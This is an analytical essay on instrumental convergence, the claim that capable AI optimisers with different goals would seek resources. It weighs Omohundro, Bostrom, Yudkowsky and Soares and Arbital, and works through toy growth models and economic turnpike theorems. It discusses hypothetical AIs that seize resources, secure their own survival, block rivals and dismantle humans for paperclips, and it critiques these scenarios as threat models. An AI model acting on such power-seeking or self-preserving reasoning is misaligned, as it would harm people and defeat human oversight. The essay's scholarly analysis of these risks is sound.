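# Whether efficient optimisers with different goals converge on acquiring resources

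## The argument and the terms needed to state it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals share some instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with something else it values, as most people pursue money. The claim bears on whether an observer who knows only that an AI is extremely good at reaching its goal can predict that it will gather resources. A resource here is anything that increases what an agent can do later, such as energy, matter, money or computing power.

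Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that an AI built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers for the job. If the convergence claim is right, an AI built to make paperclips would have reason to acquire the same matter and energy, even though its goal has nothing to do with prime numbers.

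### Goals, utilities and policies

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent how well that outcome satisfies an agent's goals. When outcomes are uncertain, an option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility.

Take an AI whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes this week. It can run the one machine it has, which yields 100 paperclips for certain, or it can spend the first few days trying to get a second machine. Say the attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, for a total of 220 paperclips, and fails with probability 0.4, which leaves time for only 40. The expected utility of trying is

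0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 40 = 148,

against 100 for staying put, so the maximiser goes after the machine. It would do the same at any chance of success above one in three. Now change nothing but the goal: let utility be 1 if the AI makes at least 100 paperclips and 0 if it makes fewer. Staying put has an expected utility of 1 and trying has 0.6, so an equally skilful agent leaves the second machine alone. This is a bounded goal, one that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy.

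Choices usually come in series, so decision theorists compare policies as well as single acts. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it may meet. One policy is to try for the second machine, then run both if the attempt succeeds and the old one if it fails. An optimal policy is one that no other available policy beats by the agent's own measure. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, draws the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. Each policy (which Tarsney calls a "strategy") gives a probability for every final outcome, and the maximiser follows a policy with the highest expected utility. Tarsney grants that this is a substantive assumption, but it concerns only how an agent gets from its goals to its acts and is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

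No real system will find the optimal policy in a world as complicated as ours. Arguments about very capable AI therefore often rest on a weaker property called instrumental efficiency. A system is instrumentally efficient if it is so good at reaching its goal that an observer cannot point to a better available plan.

### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), written for the first conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems will tend to seek resources. The paper disputes the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. It uses "drives" to mean tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

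*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, sets out the argument in steps. An intelligent system is anything that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether its builders used neural networks or theorem provers. Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware. A better algorithm benefits the system over its whole future, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.

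A self-improving system would, among other things, make its preferences more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, spending time and energy without becoming better off by their own standards. Omohundro appeals to the expected utility theorem of microeconomics, which says that an agent safe from all losses of this kind behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. A self-improving system has reason to remove such flaws wherever the repair takes few enough resources, so in the limit it becomes an expected utility maximiser. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments from sure losses to utility maximisation, and every later step of the argument assumes a maximiser.

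Omohundro then argues that a system can achieve almost any goal better with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and that a typical goal includes no concern for anyone harmed in the process.

The running example is a chess robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a later statement of the argument, gives the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it forms the subgoals of getting more of both, which it could do by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It also does better to acquire resources early, because it can use them for longer and can keep others from taking them first.

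The example uses a goal that favours its conclusion. The robot's utility function counts only chess wins, so robbing a bank is a bad option only if it puts future chess at risk. The function also has no upper limit, because there is always another game to win. Omohundro acknowledges how much depends on the way the goal is written, and proposes adding prosocial terms to the utility function and building laws and enforcement around the machines. On Omohundro's own account, then, the argument supports a default that designers can counter. The 2013 wording is also qualified, claiming that "most goals" require resources and that having more of them "usually" allows better outcomes.

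### Bostrom's two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument the form that philosophers now discuss. It split the argument into a thesis about ends and a thesis about means.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and much of the argument depends on this narrow definition. If being "rational" in some richer sense required caring about the right things, a machine could fail to be rational in that sense and still be superb at achieving its goals. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except when they fall on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but it need not make him any worse at planning.

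Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give a more mechanical argument for the thesis in *Orthogonality*. The page is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the danger of superintelligent AI. They describe a mind that could work out how to produce huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes if someone paid it enough. Another mind could run the same calculations and act directly on the results, so it would make cubes without being paid. Finding cubes dull would not stop it, because dullness plays no part in how it chooses its actions.

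The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it does not imply that an arbitrary goal would be easy to install, and Yudkowsky and Soares likewise separate it from the question of which goals a given training method tends to produce. Its role in the argument is to counter the hope that any sufficiently intelligent system would see that paperclips are pointless and turn to something better.

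Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His informal introduction to the thesis makes a stronger claim, referring to "almost any" agent rather than "many". He lists five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Bostrom finds Omohundro's word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns for convergent instrumental reasons, for example, without having a drive to do so.

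Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have reason to acquire far more resources than it needs to run its own mind. One objection is that people accumulate wealth far beyond their needs partly for status, which would not motivate a superintelligence without rivals. Bostrom replies that with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, and acquiring more would take far less effort. Building and launching a single self-copying space probe could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe, so even a marginal benefit would justify the effort. An agent whose final goal concerned only its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers that plan the planet's affairs better, or to build stronger defences around it.

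Bostrom extends this to a goal as modest as making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, an expected utility maximiser could spend further resources on repeatedly checking that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the maximiser keeps checking, and acquiring resources to do so, as long as no alternative has higher expected utility.

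Impatience does not obviously change the picture either. Let the discount factor γ be a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies value once for each step of delay. A probe launched at step *t* costs *c* and brings in resources worth *r* after a further *k* steps. Its value today is

$$\gamma^{t}\,(\gamma^{k} r - c).$$

The factor outside the bracket shrinks as *t* grows, but it never changes the sign of the expression inside. So, as Bostrom argues, if the first probe is worth launching, one a hundred million years later is too. By the same formula, an agent impatient enough to make γ^k *r* smaller than *c* never launches any.

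Bostrom also names conditions under which the conclusion fails. An agent that cannot easily acquire resources may find that gathering more is not worth the effort. The same may be true of an agent among equals, particularly one that arrives after others have taken everything within reach. Bostrom says the strategic reasoning of a superintelligence unsure whether it has rivals is not well understood. Even where the thesis holds, an observer could expect the agent to acquire resources without knowing how it would do so.

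### The strong form

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their 2025 restatement. In the book, as quoted by Lawfare, they predict a machine mind that pursues "the best, most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes". *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement, gives the reasoning about resources. They imagine an artificial superintelligence with anything from a hundred to ten million strange preferences, and living, free humans are not the best way to fulfil any of them. They expect such a system to secure its own survival, prevent the creation of rivals, push technology to its physical limits and claim the stars as resources. They think it is "likely to converge on" these classes of action "regardless of what goals it's ultimately pursuing", because "most goals can be better-achieved with more resources".

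"Regardless" is slightly too strong, since the next sentence describes the targets as useful for "almost any goal", and Yudkowsky and Soares stress the "almost". They think an AI that deeply cared about humans is possible, though they do not expect a race to superintelligence to produce one. They also mean classes of action rather than one detailed plan.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* clearly goes further than Omohundro on how much an AI would want. It argues that a mixture of preferences is insatiable if any one of them is. A person's need for oxygen has a limit, but a wish to keep improving the world may have none, in which case the two together have none. An AI could meet nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant, and a single unfinished preference would still lead it to prefer using everything else in the universe. This is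 sound for sums of utilities, provided no other preference counts against taking more. It shows that the value of another unit of resources stays above zero, but not how large that value is. The AI gains by taking the unit only if the value exceeds what it gives up to get it.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. **The system acts as an optimiser of a fixed goal.** Someone who rejects this thinks that a capable AI could have many shifting aims with no single utility function behind them, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) maintains about humans and expects of truly intelligent machines.
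2. **It finds plans that are the best available, or close to it.** The alternative is that a system could be highly capable and still overlook the plans that gather resources, or never search widely enough to meet them.
3. **For most final goals, the best available plans run through resources.** To deny this is to hold that goals differ too much in what they require for resources to be a common route.
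4. **More resources always help.** If this is false, many goals have a point beyond which another unit adds nothing.
5. **The cost of getting them is below the gain.** A critic of this premise expects effort, delay, the risk of retaliation or damage to other things the agent values to outweigh what it would acquire.

The conclusion is that most such systems would acquire as much as they can.

The first three premises show at most that such systems would gather some resources, perhaps very few. The fourth and fifth are needed to conclude that they would gather as many as they can. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accordingly separates three claims: that a goal is useful, that it is pursued, and that it is pursued to a catastrophic degree.

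The word "most" also changes meaning between the third premise, where it refers to possible goals, and the conclusion, where it refers to systems that somebody might build. Later theorems about power are attempts to count the possible goals exactly. The orthogonality thesis does not connect the two meanings, since a goal can be possible for a machine of any intelligence even if no training process would ever produce it. Predicting how actual machines will behave therefore requires a further assumption, that their goals are not concentrated among the exceptions to the third premise.

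## Whether different goals share one plan or only a kind of plan

Suppose that one very capable AI aims to make as many paperclips as possible and another aims to make as many diamonds as possible. Someone who claims that both would follow the same strategy could mean any of four things:

- The two AIs have identical policies, so they do the same thing in every situation.
- They make identical early moves and part ways only when production starts.
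- They follow plans of the same broad kind. Both gather energy, for example, but one may build solar panels and the other reactors.
- They put all the matter they can reach to the same final use.

Defenders of instrumental convergence do not claim that AIs with different goals would follow identical policies or put resources to the same final use. One AI might make steel paperclips and another diamonds, which need not contain any iron. Omohundro expects such systems to make "every joule of energy, every atom" count towards their goals, so both AIs might use up everything within reach, but they would leave different things behind.

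Defenders of the thesis do assert that the plans are of the same broad kind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* collects several recent wordings of the thesis, all about shared subgoals. Adam Bales and colleagues, for instance, take it to be the claim that "certain resource-acquiring, self-improving and shutdown-resisting subgoals" help with a wide variety of final goals. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to drivers who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. Such drivers need not use the same road or the same petrol station.

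Bostrom comes closest to claiming that different goals lead to identical early moves. He expects that a superintelligence without rivals would send self-copying probes in all directions under an extremely wide range of goals. Its infrastructure would spread in a rough sphere at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe put everything else out of reach. From far enough away, the paperclip maker's sphere and the diamond maker's sphere might look alike for a very long time. But Bostrom does not think anyone could predict the specific actions inside the sphere, since a superintelligence might exploit undiscovered physics.

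### Inferring a builder from a machine

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* works out the idea of a shared kind of plan in most detail. It dates from about 2016 and belongs to a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment. (It is a different text from the page of the same name in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement.)

The article begins with a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage currents. The traveller has no idea what the structure does but can still infer that intelligent beings built it. Manufacturing often involves moving material, and pipes of hard metal keep their shape. Many kinds of processes need energy, and a superconductor delivers it efficiently. This reasoning works whether the aliens were making cars or computers. The most efficient way to carry energy is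 probably much the same for a diamond maker as for a paperclip maker, even if it turns out not to be superconductors.

The inference is Bayesian. The probability that builders with an unknown goal would lay such cables is

$$P(\text{cables} \mid \text{builders}) = \sum_k P(\text{goal}_k)\, P(\text{cables} \mid \text{goal}_k).$$

If cables are a good means to most goals, most of the terms on the right are substantial, and so is their total. Geology alone almost never produces superconducting cables, so finding some is strong evidence of builders.

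Inferring builders from superconducting cables is sound, but it requires a much weaker premise than instrumental convergence. Suppose that only one group of builders in a hundred would use such cables, and that natural processes produce them on one planet in a billion. Finding cables would then multiply the odds in favour of builders by ten million. But someone who knew only that a planet had builders, and bet that they would use cables, would lose 99 times out of 100. The claim about AI is a forecast of this second kind, so it requires the stronger premise that most goals lead to the same kind of means.

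### Sorting policies into two classes

To state that premise, the Arbital article takes the set Π of all policies open to an agent and uses some simple description to divide it in two. One class, X, contains the policies that fit the description, and its complement, ¬X, contains the rest. An agent with utility function U_k chooses the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi_k = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[U_k \mid \pi].$$

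X is a convergent instrumental strategy if π_k falls inside X for most goals that have a compact description.

The article considers four goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, and filling the galaxies with happy beings. The best policies for these goals differ, but the article argues that all four transport matter and energy efficiently.

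The formula does not require U_k to include X. A paperclip maximiser can gather energy without valuing it for its own sake, much as people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. An AI that also valued energy for its own sake might hoard energy that it could have turned into paperclips.

The article also proposes a more exact definition of "most". The definition starts with every program between 20 and 1000 bits long in a simple programming language. It keeps those that work as utility functions, provided that a realistic amount of computing power could evaluate them and find policies that score well on them. A set of policies X is convergent if, given what we believe about the universe, "in an intuitive sense it sure looks like at least 90%" of these functions have their best findable policy in X. The 90% threshold is openly arbitrary, and deciding whether X meets it requires judgement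 rather than calculation.

That judgement is harder than the four examples make it seem. A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, enough for a line or two of code. Slightly more than half of all bit strings between 20 and 1000 bits are exactly 1000 bits long. Before any filtering, a typical program on the list is an arbitrary string close to the length limit, and is unlikely to resemble "make paperclips" or anything a company would ask an AI to do. Intuitions about paperclips and diamonds may therefore be a poor guide to 90 per cent of the list.

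Other writers use "convergent" for something much weaker. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent that has randomly selected desires and must choose one of *n* acts. Gallow calls an act convergent if the agent has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it. With ten acts, an 11 per cent chance would be enough, whereas the Arbital standard requires 90 per cent. A bias that small might matter across many agents, but it wouldn't support a fairly confident prediction about one agent, as a 90 per cent chance would.

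### Predicting an agent that plays better than the observer

The forecast also depends on the agent being good at finding the best policy. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer and a domain, if the observer cannot point to a better plan than the agent's. A modern chess program is efficient at chess relative to an ordinary person, so if it makes a move that looks like a blunder, the person should conclude that the move is better than it looks.

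If an agent is efficient, an observer can rule out some plans without knowing which one the agent will choose. Suppose someone predicts that a paperclip maximiser will follow a plan that yields *M* paperclips, and you can think of a plan that yields more, *N*. Unless one of the estimates is wrong, you can be confident that the maximiser will not follow the first plan. It may not follow yours either, because it may know a better one.

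Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict each move, but they knew it would steer towards winning positions, and they could predict the results of its moves better than the moves themselves.

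An imaginary opponent called RandomBlue shows how these two kinds of prediction differ. At every turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your chances get worse, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one.

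With Deep Blue, though, observers know the goal. When they don't know the goal, they can't predict the final result, so they have to predict an intermediate step. The article on convergence argues that this is possible if the categories are simple enough. It compares the world to an enormously complicated game that opens with a choice between "Gather more resources later" and "Never gather any more resources later". A strong player would very probably choose the former, whatever else it went on to do. That seems right, but the choice commits the player to very little, since acquiring one extra battery would satisfy it.

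The same article suggests that policies become more alike as agents become more efficient. Two very strong chess programs are more likely to solve a chess problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks lead them to different answers. But the two strong programs have the same goal, so the comparison shows that skill removes quirks, not that it makes agents with different goals act alike. A program that aimed to get itself checkmated would play less like them as it improved.

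A policy can belong to the resource-gathering class even though many of its individual acts spend resources or leave them alone. A strong chess program protects its pawns most of the time, but it will sacrifice one whenever that gives the best chance of checkmate. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would not tear down a working paperclip factory for its metal before the factory had finished its job.

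Arbital's definition of efficiency comes with the admission that nobody knows of an agent efficient relative to people in general, outside very limited domains such as noughts and crosses. Even the best chess programs have weaknesses that people can point to. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but cannot use them, while Black can hold the draw just by moving the king around. A person can see this easily, but Stockfish, a leading chess engine, rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the draw under the 50-move rule, which ends games after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

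In a comment on the Arbital definition, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that very little of interest depends on efficiency, because discussions of superintelligence usually concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and the safety problem does not change in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. The reply granted that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". Christiano's point does not weaken the case for convergence much, since an AI does not have to be efficient to notice that more energy would help it. Efficiency matters for predicting which plans the AI will *not* follow, which is the next step in the Arbital argument.

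### Why being useful is not enough

According to the Arbital article on convergence, to predict that agents with different goals will choose some kind of policy, X, it is not enough to show that X serves most of those goals better than doing nothing. There must also be no policy outside X that serves most of them better than X does. For example, paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco is more useful to someone who wants to go there than staying at home, but it is a bad prediction of what a sensible traveller will do if another seller offers a ticket for $400.

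In the article's resource example, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, initially unopposed, could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reached. If the AI is efficient, we should expect it to end up with at least that many, whatever it does. We could expect it to choose a plan without spreading only if that plan would yield more than 10^55 paperclips, and it is hard to see how one could.

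Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* argues that a paperclip maximiser would not keep people alive as trading partners or advisers, because it could get more paperclips in other ways. Trade would produce some paperclips, since both sides can gain when each specialises in what it does relatively well, but taking the people apart and putting optimised paperclip machinery in their place would produce more. People's experience could also give the AI useful suggestions, but by the article's account it would do better to archive the contents of their brains and simulate a much larger variety of agents.

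The test is fair, but its result depends on the situation. The figure of 10^55 applies to an AI that nobody opposes at the start. If others could stop it, open expansion would yield fewer expected paperclips, and we would have to redo the comparison with trade. The result also depends on the goal. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would delay the milk, so this agent's best policy is in ¬X.

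Arbital's claim about convergence concerns what happens by default for the vast majority of possible goals, so exceptions do not refute it. If the goal is to make paperclips without using any superconductors, the best plan will not include superconducting cables. Engineers might also build an AI with a limited task and a penalty for large effects on the world, and such an AI might take only what the task required. The article treats convergence as a fact about the whole space of possible agents, not as a forecast of what a particular laboratory will build.

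Its example of an oak tree shows this limit. If a particular oak is precious to you, you will not cut it down for the wood, even though most of the other utility functions you might have had would favour doing so. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable basis for predicting what an agent will do only while we know almost nothing about its goal, and any evidence about that goal should change the prediction.

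### A model with one resource and ten steps

A small model shows how much of a plan different goals can share. An agent starts with 1 unit of a general resource and has 10 steps. At each step it can either double its stock or convert all of it into the good it wants. Conversion uses up the stock, so the agent only has to decide how many times to double before converting. After *n* doublings, it has 2^*n* units to convert.

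Suppose one unit of the resource makes *a* paperclips or *b* diamonds, and each agent values its output in proportion to the amount. If they convert after *n* doublings, the paperclip maker gets *a* × 2^*n* paperclips and the diamond maker gets *b* × 2^*n* diamonds. Both amounts grow with *n*, so whatever *a* and *b* are, the best plan is to double nine times and convert all 512 units at the tenth step. The two agents make the same first nine moves, so an observer could not tell them apart until the tenth.

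Now add a discount factor γ. Doubling *n* times before converting is then worth

$$\gamma^n \times 2^n = (2\gamma)^n$$

times as much as converting at once. If γ is above 1/2, waiting pays and the plan stays the same. If γ is below 1/2, every doubling makes things worse and the agent converts immediately. With γ = 0.9, nine doublings are worth about 198 times as much as immediate conversion. With γ = 0.4 they are worth about 0.13 times as much. The formula for the space probes gives the same threshold of 1/2 when a probe costs 1 unit and brings in 2 units one step later.

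In this model, what an agent wants to make doesn't affect its early moves, but how heavily it discounts the future does. A patient paperclip maker and a patient diamond maker make the same moves for nine steps, but a very impatient paperclip maker differs from both at the first. If the diamond maker has only 4 steps, it converts at the fourth, so it matches the patient paperclip maker for only three. With no deadline and γ above 1/2, there is no best plan, because doubling once more is always better than converting now.

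The model's result depends on strong assumptions. Doubling never fails, no rivals compete for the resource or retaliate, and the goals have no ceiling, so the last paperclip is worth as much as the first. The model also assumes that one resource serves every goal equally well. Tarsney sees some support for convergence on all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power, but calls the connection tenuous because the idea of a resource that helps with *any* end "involves quite a bit of idealization".

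Without that assumption, the plans can have no moves in common. Suppose each step can double a stock of either iron or carbon, but not both. The paperclip maker doubles its iron nine times and the diamond maker doubles its carbon nine times. They never make the same move, though each spends nine of its ten steps acquiring resources. Real AIs would probably share some moves but not all, since mining iron and making diamond both take energy.

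Omohundro argues that systems with many different goals have reason to make efficiency improvements early. But he also argues that a system should divide resources among its parts until a little more given to any part would add the same expected utility. That balance depends on the utility function, so a chess robot and a mining robot would generally end up with different parts in different proportions. Theorems from growth economics deal with more realistic cases in which many goods help produce one another.

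### How the description of the plan matters

In the version with iron and carbon, whether the agents converge depends on how we describe what they do, because both acquire resources but only one acquires iron. Arbital similarly argues that it is reasonable to guess that most goals favour acquiring resources, but much less reasonable to guess that they favour mining with pickaxes, since there is very likely a better tool or source.

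Broader descriptions pass the test more easily. If 90 per cent of goals have their best policy in X, then at least 90 per cent have it in any class that contains X. The broadest class contains all policies, so it includes the best policy for every goal, and an observer learns nothing from this.

In the ten-step model, an agent has eleven possible plans, leaving aside which good it makes. It can convert at any one of the ten steps or never convert. The prediction "it will double at least once" fits ten of these plans, while "it will double nine times and then convert" fits only one. Both predictions are correct for every agent with γ above 1/2, but the first would usually be correct even if the agent picked its plan at random.

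Arbital requires X to have a simple description, which stops anyone from listing the best policy for every goal and calling the list a strategy. But someone could still choose a class so broad that the claim conveys very little, and this is easy to do with the word "resource". If a resource is whatever helps an agent reach its goal, then agents with all sorts of goals trivially have a use for resources. Gallow makes this complaint about "power". If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is a tautology that power is worth having. Cost-free birthday candles are worth having in the same sense, but that is no reason to expect a superintelligence to have them. On a definition like that, someone who does not know an agent's goal does not know what power would look like for it either, and has no reason to think that its gain must be humanity's loss.

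The claim becomes informative when it specifies things that can be identified without knowing the goal, such as energy, matter and computing power, and roughly how much of them the agent will take. "The AI will take control of far more energy than it needs to run itself" is a testable prediction, which the agent fetching milk would falsify. It is also much closer to what people worry about, because people need that energy too.

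## Economic theorems in which the best way to grow does not depend on the aim

In the ten-step doubling model, a paperclip maker and a diamond maker made the same early moves because one resource served them both. Economists have proved similar results under much more general conditions. They were writing about landowners, national economies and investors, but the mathematics applies to any agent that meets the conditions, including an AI.

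### Fisher's separation theorem

In *The Theory of Interest* (1930), the American economist Irving Fisher imagined a landowner who could use a plot for farming, forestry or mining. Farming pays $450 a year for ever. Forestry pays nothing for two years, then rises to $500 a year and stays there. The mine pays $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year after that, until it runs out after ten years. Fisher compared the three by their present value, which is the sum that would produce the same payments if the owner lent it at the market rate of interest. At 5 per cent, the mine is worth $9,110, the farm $9,000 and the forest $8,820.

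If owners can borrow and lend freely at 5 per cent, the mine is better than the farm even for an owner who wants a steady income. They can lend out most of the mine's early income, live partly and then wholly on the returns, and so receive $455.50 every year instead of the farm's $450. An owner who prefers the forest's pattern of income can also choose the mine, and receive $516 a year where the forest would have paid $500. Every owner therefore chooses the mine, regardless of what they want to buy or when.

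HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* describes how Jack Hirshleifer later presented the separation theorem as a two-step decision. The owner first picks the investment with the highest present value, then borrows or lends to get the pattern of spending they want. Their preferences affect only the second step.

An investment that costs 100 now and returns 121 in a year has a present value of 121 / 1.10 = 110 when the market rate is 10 per cent. A saver with 100 will have 121 next year by investing it, but only 110 by lending it. A spender with 100 who wants everything today can invest it, borrow 110 against the return, spend that now and repay 121 in a year. Both therefore do better by investing. Without a lending market, the saver still invests, but the spender can have money today only by keeping the 100, and may refuse the investment. Fisher saw this problem in people who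 were "land poor". Someone who owned nothing but young forests and could not borrow against them would have to starve or sell them.

In most real markets, borrowers pay a higher rate than savers earn. Hirshleifer (1958), in *On the Theory of Optimal Investment Decision*, concluded that no rule could then identify the best investment independently of what the owner wanted to consume. Puu and Ruiz (2008), in *Investment decisions reconsidered*, proved that all owners still prefer one project to another if it has the higher value under every possible sequence of borrowing and saving rates over its life. Suppose savings earn 10 per cent and loans cost 15 per cent. The investment that returns 121 is worth 110 at the saving rate and about 105 at the loan rate, so both people accept it. If loans cost 25 per cent, it is worth only 96.80 to the spender, who refuses it.

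Even in a perfect market, the best investment under the theorem depends on the interest rate, so it can differ between times and places. Fisher's landowners would all farm at a rate of 4½ per cent and all plant trees at 4 per cent, because they all face the same rate.

Fisher also pointed out that a whole society cannot change its income by borrowing and lending, "since there is no one outside to trade with". An AI that traded in ordinary markets would be roughly in the landowner's position, and its impatience might have little effect on what it invested in. If it controlled the entire economy, it would have nobody to borrow from, so its impatience would again affect those choices.

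An agent that cannot borrow can grow only by reinvesting its returns. Cantor and Lippman (1983), in *Investment Selection with Imperfect Capital Markets*, studied investors under a borrowing constraint and concluded that they should rank projects by internal rate of return instead of present value. The internal rate of return is the interest rate at which a project would just break even (21 per cent in the example above), and Cantor and Lippman connected it to how fast an investor's wealth can grow in the long run. The turnpike theorem concerns long-run growth in an economy with many goods.

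### The turnpike theorem

A turnpike is a toll road. The quickest way to make a long journey is often to drive to the turnpike, stay on it for most of the way and leave it near the destination, even if another route is more direct. Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, trace the economic version of this idea to a 1949 memorandum by Paul Samuelson. Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow brought it to a wider audience in a 1958 book.

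The theorem uses a model of a closed economy devised by the mathematician John von Neumann. Each production process turns stocks of goods into other stocks one period later, and doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. Growth is balanced if every stock grows by the same factor, so their proportions stay fixed. Some set of proportions allows the fastest balanced growth, and the path that keeps to those proportions is called the turnpike.

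Suppose a planner is given a set of starting stocks and *T* periods, and cares only about the stocks at the end. Roy Radner (1961), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, proved that, under certain conditions, every optimal plan stays close to the turnpike in all but at most *N* periods, where *N* does not depend on *T*. *N* can depend on the starting stocks, the terminal aim and how close the plans must stay. But if the horizon is long enough, two planners with different terminal aims will both spend nearly all their time near the same path.

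An economy with two goods shows why. Suppose the paperclip maker and the diamond maker can no longer double iron or carbon separately, because production needs both. An agent that puts in *x* units of iron and *y* units of carbon gets 4√(*xy*) units of output, which it can divide between iron and carbon as it likes. Equal amounts of the two double the total, a mix of 80 to 20 multiplies it by only 1.6, and iron alone produces nothing, so the turnpike is an even mix.

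Both agents start with 80 units of iron and 20 of carbon, and have ten steps. The first step yields each agent 160 units. Both split their output evenly between iron and carbon after each of the first nine steps, so the total doubles at every step after the first. At the tenth step the paperclip maker takes all its output as iron and the diamond maker takes all of its output as carbon, which gives each agent 81,920 units of the material it wants. If the paperclip maker had kept its stocks at 80 per cent iron until the last step, it would have ended up with 10,995 units of iron.

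The proof works by adding up what a plan loses when it leaves the turnpike. First, value the stocks at prices for which no process beats the turnpike's rate of growth. Here a price of 1 for each unit will do. A period that starts with an even mix multiplies the value by 2. A period that starts with a mix of 80 to 20, or a more lopsided one, multiplies it by at most 1.6, which is 0.8 × 2. If a plan has τ lopsided periods, its final value is at most

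$$100 \times 0.8^{\tau} \times 2^{T}.$$

The agent always has a simple alternative. It can throw away 60 units of iron, start with 20 of each material and double every time, which leaves it with 40 × 2^*T* units of whatever it wants. The best plan must do at least as well, so

$$100 \times 0.8^{\tau} \times 2^{T} \;\geq\; 40 \times 2^{T}.$$

The factor 2^*T* cancels, leaving 0.8^τ ≥ 0.4, which holds only if τ is 4 or less. The best plan therefore has at most four lopsided periods, however long it lasts. Losing 20 per cent in each lopsided period soon outweighs any advantage of starting with more of the material the agent finally wants.

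McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, applied the same method to economies whose technology changes over time, without assuming that the best path is balanced. Plans can then converge on one another even when no fixed set of proportions is best. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, also let production possibilities change, and found conditions under which the prices associated with different efficient paths converge.

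According to Khan and Piazza, McKenzie distinguished three stages at which plans can cluster: early, among plans that start at the same point but end at different ones; in the middle, among plans whose start and end points may both differ; and late, among plans that start at different points and have no fixed end point. Early clustering is closest to the convergence claim about AI, because it concerns agents in the same situation with different aims.

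Radner identified two conditions as the most restrictive. The first is that the planner's preferences over final stocks must be homogeneous, meaning roughly that they do not change character as the stocks get larger. This excludes goals with a ceiling. In the example, an agent that wants only 100 units of iron at the end could have them after a single step. With ten steps available, it has a vast number of equally good plans, most of which never go near the turnpike. The second condition is that only one direction of growth is the most profitable. The version of the doubling model in which iron and carbon double separately fails this condition, because pure iron grows as fast as pure carbon.

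Radner's planner also gets nothing from consumption along the way. Economists have extended the theorem to planners who consume as they go, but the standard proofs for planners who discount the future require a discount factor close to 1. With a small enough discount factor, the best path can cycle or be chaotic.

### Portfolio turnpikes

The growth models above contain no risk, but an agent acquiring resources in the real world might lose what it has. Financial economists study this problem by modelling an investor who divides their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one, adjusts the split over time and cares only about their final wealth.

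The best split depends on the investor's relative risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike gambles over a given proportion of their wealth. For a utility function *U* of wealth *w*, it is

$$R(w) = -\frac{w\,U''(w)}{U'(w)}.$$

An investor with *R* = 1 at every level of wealth is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their wealth. An investor with *R* = 5 would refuse a coin toss that would either double their wealth or reduce it by a sixth.

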